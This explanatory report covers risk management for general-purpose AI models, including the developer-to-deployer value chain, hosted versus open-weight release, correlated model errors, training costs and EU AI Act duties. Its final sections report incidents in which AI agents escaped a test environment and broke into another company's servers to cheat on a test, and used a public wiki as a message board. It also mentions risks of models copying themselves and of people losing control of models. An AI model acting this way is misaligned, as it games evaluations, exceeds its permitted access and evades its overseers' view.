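# Managing the risks of large general-purpose AI models before and after deployment

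## General-purpose models, the companies around them, and the points where risk can be managed

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks, such as summarising text, writing computer code or answering questions, and that companies can build into many products. The EU's AI Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and their suitability for "a variety of downstream systems or applications", as quoted by Aspen Digital, a US policy programme.

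Most earlier AI products did one job, and whoever trained the model usually knew what it was for. One company trains a large general-purpose model once, and many other companies and very many people then use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A flaw in the model is present wherever the model is used, and the company that trained it cannot know most of the uses in advance. Someone therefore has to decide when to deal with each danger and which company should do it.

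*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses safety engineers' definition of risk, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A measure can therefore lower risk by making a harm less likely or less severe.

### How a model is made

Developers first collect text, images and sound, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. For computing power, they buy or rent tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then train a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, given by a number called a weight. The first round of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever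 the output is wrong. The result is a "base model", in practice a very large file of weights that anyone with a copy can run and change.

A base model contains a great deal of information but is not yet very useful as a product, so developers shape it through further training, called post-training. They may fine-tune the model, which means training it on a smaller, chosen set of data, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks, and penalises the others. Developers also add many of their safeguards at this stage, which are measures to keep the model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, or add safeguards outside it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions or answers.

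Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, according to Bengio and colleagues. Some of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Developers commonly publish the results in a "model card" or "system card".

A developer can then use the model internally, and may never release it outside the company. If it does, it can release the model in stages, starting with a few users and widening access as evidence comes in. After that, other firms adapt the model, people use it, and the developer gathers feedback and fine-tunes it again. For this reason, Gipiškis and colleagues treat safety engineering as a loop that should continue after the product reaches the market.

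### The value chain, and a hospital at the end of it

The value chain is the sequence of companies involved with a model, from those that supply its inputs to those that use the result. In *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) divide it into "upstream" companies, which train the models, and "downstream" companies, which turn them into applications. They note that one model, OpenAI's GPT-3, was already used in more than 600 apps with over 100 intended purposes.

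In a hypothetical example of these roles, a hospital buys an assistant that listens to consultations and drafts notes for patients' records. The doctor reads, corrects and signs each draft. A small software firm built the assistant by fine-tuning a large AI company's general-purpose model on medical notes and connecting it to speech recognition and the hospital's record system. The AI company trained its model on data that contractors had labelled, using another company's chips in a third company's data centre.

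The AI company is the developer (called a "model provider" in EU law). The software firm is a downstream developer, a company that modifies a model or builds it into a product. The hospital is the deployer because it uses an AI system in its own work. The labelling contractors, the chip maker and the data-centre company are suppliers. Engineers also distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is everything the doctor uses: the model, the microphone software, the filters, the screen and the link to the records.

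According to Küspert and colleagues, the upstream company researches, designs and trains the model, sometimes checks it for general faults, and decides how to release it and what to charge. Downstream companies choose the specific use and the data for fine-tuning, and can test the product in the setting where it will be used. The AI company can measure how often its model invents facts in general, but the software firm or the hospital has to find out whether the assistant confuses two similar drug names in a noisy ward.

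Real chains are more complicated than this one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, sorts companies into three groups in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026): suppliers of inputs, companies that build and operate AI systems, and users. It adds that the groups overlap, because a company that trains models may also design chips or collect data. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points to products that combine several models and services, and to cloud and model platforms that carry many models and act as intermediaries between developers and everyone else. The software firm might well take its speech recognition from one company and its text model from another, and rent both through a platform. If the hospital's IT department then fine-tunes the assistant on local records, the hospital becomes a downstream developer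 too. This complexity is one reason people disagree about how to divide duties along the chain.

### Hosted and open-weight release

How much the developer can still do after release depends on how it released the model. There are two main routes.

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. The software firm reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. When a consultation ends, the firm's software sends the transcript to those computers and receives a draft note. The firm usually pays by subscription or per use. Because every request passes through machines it controls, the developer can watch for misuse, limit how much a customer uses, close an account or improve the safeguards. It can also discontinue the model, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The firm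 may have little power to inspect or retrain the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer uploads the files with some documentation, the software firm downloads them, and the two need no further contact. The firm can then examine the weights, alter them, and run the model on the hospital's own machines, so patients' words never leave the building. The firm must find its own computing power, which can be difficult. The developer earns money only indirectly, for instance by selling support, and may never learn about the hospital. If it later discovers that the model gets dosages wrong, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make the firm install it.

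Küspert and colleagues call this second route "open-source". Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" for most such models, because their developers withhold the training data and code. Bengio and colleagues also describe a seven-step scale of access, which runs from models that outsiders cannot access, through chatbots, APIs, APIs that allow fine-tuning and downloadable weights, to releases that include the data and code, with or without restrictions on use. The two routes can also be combined. A cloud company can host an open-weight model and rent out access to it. The company can then monitor its own copy and cut off access to it, but has no control over other copies.

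Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones in capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

### Before and after what?

Writers on AI policy call a measure ex ante if it comes before a certain event and ex post if it comes after, but they do not always mean the same event. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) uses ex ante for preventing harm and ex post for responding to it, so the event is the harm. In the AI Now Institute's glossary entry *Ex post*, the event is the start of the regulated activity, and the example is a drug company's liability for harm that the public suffers after a drug goes on sale. Meyers and colleagues divide duties into "pre-market" and "post-market", so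 the event is the sale.

A large model has at least four such events: the start of training, the first use inside the developer's own company, the release, and the harm. Suppose the developer of the hospital's model runs a safety test a week before release, when its staff have already been working with the model for two months. The test is ex ante relative to the release but ex post relative to internal use. Similarly, if the developer closes the account of someone who has been probing the hosted model for help with a crime, it acts after release but before harm. In ordinary usage, ex ante covers whatever comes before the release or before the harm, and ex post covers what comes after either, including repair, withdrawal, penalties and compensation. This usage is good enough for most purposes, as long as the event is named whenever the label depends on which one is meant.

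*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes bow tie analysis, a method that safety engineers use. An organisation writes one unwanted event in the middle of a diagram, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and reactive controls go between the event and the consequences. For a hospital that uses an AI assistant to draft patient records, the event might be that a wrong dose enters a patient's record. Testing the assistant on recorded consultations and having the doctor read the draft are then preventive controls, and the pharmacist's check of the prescription is a reactive one. If the hospital instead chooses the patient taking the wrong dose as the event, the pharmacist's check becomes preventive, even though the check itself is the same.

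Some controls belong on both sides of the diagram even when the event stays the same. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* considers a model that copies itself during or just after training, and lists physical access controls both among the measures that prevent the copying and among those that limit the damage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the same diagram to a larger event, people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. Limits on computing power are on the preventive side, and internationally coordinated shutdown plans are on the other.

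Incident reporting, the systematic documenting and sharing of cases in which AI has caused harm, shows most clearly why the line between ex ante and ex post measures moves. Suppose a hospital finds a wrong dose, corrects the record and tells its software firm. The firm traces the error to the model and tells the developer, who adjusts the model and warns its other customers. These steps are ex post for the first patient, but ex ante for a patient in another hospital whose doctor would have met the same error a month later.

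The stages are also approximate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the life of an AI system into design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. It notes that these boundaries are blurred by AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little supervision. If the assistant starts to order blood tests and book follow-up appointments as well as draft notes, its behaviour depends on the tools and situations it meets in use, so testing before deployment reveals less of it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds a similar problem in the EU AI Act, which assumes fairly stable systems and clearly separate roles.

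### Who can do what, and when

The table gives one typical measure for each of the four kinds of company at each of three stages. "Before" means before the company passes its part on to the next one or, in the hospital's case, to its doctors. The hospital's trial therefore comes long after the developer's release, but before any patient depends on the assistant.

| Company | Before it passes its part on | While people use the product | After a harm |
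|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier (data, chips, computing power, hosting) | Filter hazardous material out of training data | Watch for suspicious use of its computing power | Remove a harmful model from its hosting platform |
| Developer (the AI company) | Test the model for dangerous abilities | Monitor a hosted model and close abusive accounts | Correct the model or its safeguards |
| Downstream developer (the software firm) | Test the assistant on recorded consultations | Log errors and doctors' corrections | Repair the product and warn other customers |
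| Deployer (the hospital) | Try the assistant in one clinic | Have a doctor check every draft | Correct the record and report the incident |

The developer's measures in the last two columns work fully only for a hosted model. With open weights, the developer cannot monitor the copies that others run, and a correction reaches only those who choose to install it.

People who want to reduce the risks of large models disagree about which part of this table deserves the most effort. Some think the most important work happens before release, mostly at the developer. Others would regulate how companies use models in hospitals, banks or schools more than the models themselves. A third group would make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them work out the precautions. A fourth would focus on the suppliers of data and computing power and the platforms that distribute models.

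Most people combine these views in some proportion, which has an old precedent in economics. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concluded that society generally does best to use safety regulation and liability for harm together.

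## The case for managing risk before release

People who want most safety work to happen before release think it is a poor plan to release a large general-purpose model with faults and correct them after users complain, though a company can do this with an ordinary app. So many people use such a model that a fault can hurt many of them before anyone corrects it. The fault can also appear in all of the many products built on the model. The developer has spent so much on the model that it will be slow to withdraw or retrain it. Many supporters add that some harms are hidden or permanent, so neither a correction nor compensation can put them right.

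These claims rest on different evidence, and some have much better support than others.

### Scale

The total harm from a fault is the number of users times the share it hurts each week times the number of weeks before someone corrects it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. With that many, a fault that hurts one user in 100,000 each week hurts 12,000 people a week. If the company takes eight weeks to notice and correct the fault, the total is 96,000. The total would be lower if only some of the users had the faulty model.

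A one-in-100,000 fault is also too rare for most customers to notice a pattern. A hospital where 500 doctors use a note-writing assistant would expect one such case every 200 weeks, or nearly four years, and would probably treat it as a one-off mistake. To detect the fault, someone has to collect reports from many customers, and there may be little time to do this while the number of users is still small. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release, as the legal scholar Noam Kolt points out in the *Washington University Law Review*.

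To have a 95% chance of seeing this fault even once in testing, the developer would need about 300,000 people to use the model realistically for a week, which is already a small release. Scale is therefore a better argument for staged release than for long testing inside the company. If the developer gives the model to one million people first, the fault hurts about ten of them a week, and the developer has a fair chance of noticing it before everyone else gets the model.

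### One model under many products

*Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, warns that one model's shortcomings could spread to thousands of products worldwide. A hospital's note-writing assistant and a pharmacy's checking tool may come from different vendors and still run on the same model. If that model confuses two drug names, the pharmacy's tool may miss the errors that the hospital's assistant makes.

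Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal version to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still leave everyone worse off. Organisations that share a rule make the same mistakes, whereas the mistakes of independent assessors would partly cancel out, even if each assessor were less precise.

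Changing supplier helps an unhappy customer only if the new supplier's model makes different mistakes. Several research teams have measured how often this happens.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one dataset of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. On average, they agreed 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had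 different designs. If this continues, models' errors will become more alike as the models improve.

Some of this agreement comes from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, on which all 37 models tested were marked wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one question, and 36 chose the same wrong option on six more questions. Flaws in the test partly explain this, because good models will agree with each other and be marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Very hard questions could also cause shared failures, even if the models have no flaw in common.

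Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate difficulty from other causes. Nine models from seven model families judged 1,000 items, most of them asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, 100 people had already given an answer, and the majority view counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number was below one. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

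effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 2.2. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure. The panel's majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent votes would have been. Item difficulty, judged by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of that gap (14% when the items were divided more finely). So the models seem to share weaknesses that people do not, at least on this kind of task.

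Kohli's panel included some fairly old models, such as GPT-4o. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) used a larger and newer set of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. All 67 also failed on 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without answer options.

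Chen's figures are also encouraging for a customer who wants to switch. On a hard multiple-choice test with 15 models, the best model was right 85% of the time, and at least one of the 15 was right 97% of the time. Some other model had the correct answer to about four-fifths of the questions that the best one missed. But it was hard to know which model to ask, and the automatic methods that Chen tried for choosing one for each question captured almost none of this gain.

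This suggests that switching models works better for known faults than for unknown ones. A hospital that knows its model confuses two drug names can test a rival model on those names before buying it, but switching gives the hospital much less protection against faults it hasn't discovered.

Nor does it gain much by having a second company's model check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim, which means that neither raises an alarm. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate of shared acceptance is:

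*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When one model checks another, picking a checker that makes fewer errors matters more than picking one from another company. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of them. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity, and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. At those correlations, both models would accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims, respectively. In the study's data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. A second way of reading the verdicts reversed the order, with 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

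All this evidence comes from test questions and short judgments, so it does not directly measure whether two hospital AI assistants would give the same wrong dose, or whether the same trick would defeat two chatbots' safeguards. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a competitor's model is free of a fault just because another company trained it.

Kim and colleagues' job-market simulations give mixed evidence on how much damage shared errors do. In one, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, though some may have been poor candidates whom every firm should have rejected. In another simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found a job got one nearer the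 top of their own preference list when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

Raghavan, who helped start this line of research, now thinks the critics of monoculture have gone too far. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that some objections to monoculture have force but none is decisive in general, and they warn against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture. The paper is about decisions such as hiring and lending, and its conclusion applies less well to safety checks, where a second opinion is meant to catch what the first one missed.

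### What a model costs, and why its developer may keep it

Estimates of training costs vary widely, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about $490 million. It reached that figure in two ways, using the hourly price of renting the chips and, separately, the wear on purchased chips plus electricity. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows that the most expensive known training run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

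The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Final runs accounted for 23% of this kind of spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, and energy for only 2–6%.

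Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, which sells networking equipment to data centres, gives a much higher figure. According to the Chinese news item *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, from Wallstreetcn, Patel says a leading model now costs $3–5 billion to train, must bring in $20–30 billion to pay for itself, and is out of date within months. He has no special access to developers' accounts, so his figures may be unreliable.

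A high training cost can make a developer reluctant to withdraw a model, even though in textbook economics only future costs and income should count, because the money already spent is gone either way. Once training is paid for, the company may keep most of the income from a popular model after running costs, and it gives that up by withdrawing the model. Managers may also find it hard to abandon something they have spent so much on, and investors expect a return.

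Developers also have future bills to pay. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure across the whole company in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which discusses the company's share prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with such commitments needs steady income. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down development unless the rest of the industry does too. A developer that withdraws a model alone has a similar worry, since its customers can move to a competitor the same day.

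The strength of this premise depends on what the repair involves. Retraining a model from scratch repeats the final run but not most of the experiments that led to it. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of what the company spent on computing for research. Many repairs don't require retraining from scratch, because the developer can fine-tune the model or change a filter. If Patel is right that models last only months, a developer can sometimes make the correction in a successor it was going to train anyway.

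The cost argument for checks before release is a stronger argument for checks before and during training, when stopping or changing course can still save money. By the week before release, the developer has already paid for the training. If a test then reveals a serious danger, the company will be about as tempted to carry on as it would be a month later. Release adds some pressure to carry on, because customers start to build products on the model and will complain if it disappears, but most of the spending comes before then.

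### Harms that no later remedy reaches

Compensation and repair depend on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to its cause. A patient who receives slightly worse treatment because of an error in an AI-drafted note may never find out. If a chatbot nudges millions of people towards one opinion, no single person has suffered enough to bring a claim. Other harms are obvious but permanent, such as a death or the spread of private information across the internet. Lawsuits are poorly suited to remedying any of these harms, and correcting the model protects only the people who use it afterwards.

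Kolt makes the fullest version of this argument, which concerns rare and extreme events, such as an AI system making critical infrastructure malfunction. Kolt calls these events "algorithmic black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for events with enormous effects that are hard to foresee and easy to explain afterwards. New abilities can appear without warning as developers build larger models, and can go unnoticed if nobody tests for them. Developers compete to build the most capable systems, and they are unlikely to bear the full cost of harm to society. People, including lawmakers, also tend to neglect unlikely disasters. Kolt concludes that market forces will probably not deal with these risks, and that governments should give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare the costs and benefits of a rule.

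A one-in-10,000 chance of 10 million deaths and a certainty of 1,000 deaths have the same average toll. Someone who follows Kolt will still spend more to prevent the first, because no society could learn from it by trial and error without intolerable harm.

But if nobody knows what a disaster would look like, a developer cannot write a test for it, and a model can pass every existing test and still cause one. Kolt accounts for this by proposing a portfolio of different regulatory strategies, chosen so that they do not all fail together, and constant experiments to see which ones work. Tests before release would be one part of that portfolio.

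Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, accepts that risk-based regulation is good at preventing crises in areas such as public health and national security, but argues that it concentrates on measurable risks and so misses diffuse harms such as the slow loss of trust in public information. A safety test run the week before release cannot show how a chatbot will affect public debate over five years. For this kind of harm, Abiri prefers changing companies' incentives, including through more competition and a legal duty to protect users' interests.

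Governments have offered broader reasons for acting early. When the European Commission prepared the EU's AI Act, it cited features that make AI systems hard to understand and predict, such as opacity, complexity and continually changing behaviour. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, describes this reasoning but disagrees with the resulting uniform rules, because systems that do different jobs cause different harms. Opacity is equally a reason to doubt that tests will find problems before release and that problems will come to light quickly afterwards.

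### What would have to be true

These arguments mostly do not show that late repair is impossible. The clearest exception is a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall. Permanent harm is another, because nobody can undo the injury, although the model itself may be easy to correct. High training costs show only that some repairs are expensive and that developers have a motive to delay them, which a law or a large enough penalty could change. When a model is widely used, slow repair allows more harm, which is a reason to look for faults faster as well as earlier.

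Several of the premises are also reasons not to delay release. Suppose the model spares one user in 100,000 a week some equally serious harm, for instance by spotting a dangerous combination of drugs. With 1.2 billion users, each week of delay means that 12,000 people suffer a harm the model would have prevented. Wide reach also has a benefit, because one correction to a hosted model can improve every product that uses it. Delay also reduces the earnings of an expensive model with a short life. If a successor will replace it after six months, four extra weeks of testing take up about 15% of its earning time.

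Managing risk before release is justified only if tests find the dangers that matter, or at least show which models are more likely to have them. Someone then has to act on a bad result, even though the developer has already paid for the training. The harm people would suffer between release and repair also has to be greater than the benefit they lose by waiting, after allowing for the chance that the tests find nothing. These conditions are easiest to meet for a severe and permanent danger that experts already know how to look for, such as detailed help with making a biological weapon, especially in a model that anyone will be able to download. They are hardest to meet for small, visible mistakes in a hosted model, such as wrong dates in a summary, which users will report and the developer can correct within days.

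## What laws and proposals ask of developers before release

Checks before release are useful only if a bad result changes what the developer does. Governments differ widely in what they require. In the EU, the developer of a very capable model must assess its risks before release and decide whether they are acceptable, and a regulator can challenge that decision later. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. China requires a company to pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the public. Some researchers would go further and make developers wait for approval, as drug companies do, but no such proposal for general-purpose models has become law.

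### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, separate from its rules for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

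Models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models, have stricter rules. Under Article 51 of the Act, the law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For a model of the standard design, the usual approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

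Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. With the same data, a model reaches the threshold at about 110 billion weights.

Counting operations lets the regulator identify which models to watch before they are finished and tested. The developer must also notify the Commission while developing such a model. But the count measures effort, which is only loosely related to danger, and better training methods can give a smaller model the same abilities as a larger one. Article 51 therefore lets the Commission add a smaller model to the stricter group if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when changes in technology make it outdated.

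### What the Act requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to every developer of a general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free and open-source models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

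For models with systemic risk, Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds four duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and the computers it runs on from intruders. The article sets no deadline for finishing the tests and no result a model must achieve.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* details how developers can meet their duties. Independent experts wrote its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the European Commission, this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models have systemic risk. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it meets its duties in some other adequate way. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the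 safety and security chapter.

### From listing the risks to deciding on release

A developer that follows the Code first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and must finish it at least two weeks before releasing the model. During training, the developer runs quick tests, many of them automated, at points chosen in advance, such as when the computing power used reaches a certain amount. It must also complete a longer process before release.

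The developer starts by listing the systemic risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The developer must then look for other risks by considering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk on the list, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

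Next the developer tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". Testers have to try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as the criminals in the scenario could. They should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the dangerous ability. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most of these tests.

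Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The developer then compares the results with the limits it set in its Framework. For the four compulsory risks, these limits are "tiers" based on what the model can do. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards before release if it helps 20% of novices complete a certain laboratory task, and in tests its model helps 12%. The Code also requires a safety margin, because testers may have missed something and users may get around the safeguards. If the margin is ten percentage points, the total is 22%, so the developer must treat the model as over the limit.

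If the developer judges all the risks acceptable, it can release the model. Otherwise it must withhold the model or restrict access to it, add safeguards, and repeat the process. The same rule covers further development and use of the model, so a finding of unacceptable risk could in principle stop a training run.

The weakest part of this process is that the developer sets its own limits. There are good reasons for this, since the science is changing quickly and the developer knows its model better than anyone else, but the developer also wants to sell the model. To limit this conflict of interest, the Code requires the developer to explain in writing why its limits are good enough. It also recommends a structure in which a senior executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of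 Practice* (2026) is a guide to these internal roles, which suggests that companies had found them unclear.

The developer must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, by the day of release. The report contains the developer's test results and its reasons for going ahead. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 working days after release, provided that the developer first sends a shorter one with the main justification. In either case, the developer does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

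After release, the developer must monitor the model and give outside researchers access to it. It must report a serious incident within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved: 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. It must also update the Model Report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace it.

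### What the AI Office can do about a dangerous model

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission can now demand documents and information from developers. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can use these Article 92 powers if the documents are not enough to show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

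Article 101 backs these requests with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. €15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. Developers can be fined for intentionally or negligently giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request under Article 93.

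Despite these powers, under the Act a developer can release a model without a permit or a prior evaluation by the Commission. Article 92 contains no pre-release evaluation step, although Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the Commission is worried, it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make any resulting promises legally binding.

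The AI Office quickly used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. Reports differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that the Commission has not said that they were, and that most requests went to companies it was not already talking to informally.

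By then the Office had a serious case to deal with. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Stan (2026) calls this the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

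Another case raised doubts about how promptly OpenAI reports incidents. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had been using a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report, but would not say when. According to press reports that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Whether OpenAI broke the "undue delay" rule depends on when the report arrived and whether the incident counts as serious.

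On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies about safety incidents. None of these reports mentions an actual fine or recall.

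The unit that carries out this work had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan. That is about one person for each company that received a request for information, and a single developer's testing team may be larger. The Commission can hire outside experts, and it also has help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and members of the public. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a software firm that builds a hospital's note-writing assistant report a developer that gives it inadequate documentation. These sources should help a small unit decide where to look, but they mostly help after release, and 36 people could not thoroughly review every new model in the days before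 it comes out.

### Models that nobody outside the company can use

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a legal problem with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, argues that this is a structural gap, because a model can do real damage to other companies during a test while its developer has no plan to release it and perhaps no duties under Article 55.

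There are arguments on the other side. Article 55 mentions risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code applies to the whole life of a model, and a developer that signs it promises to assess risk before continuing development. Stan identifies one of the two escaped models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exception for research models is harder to invoke.

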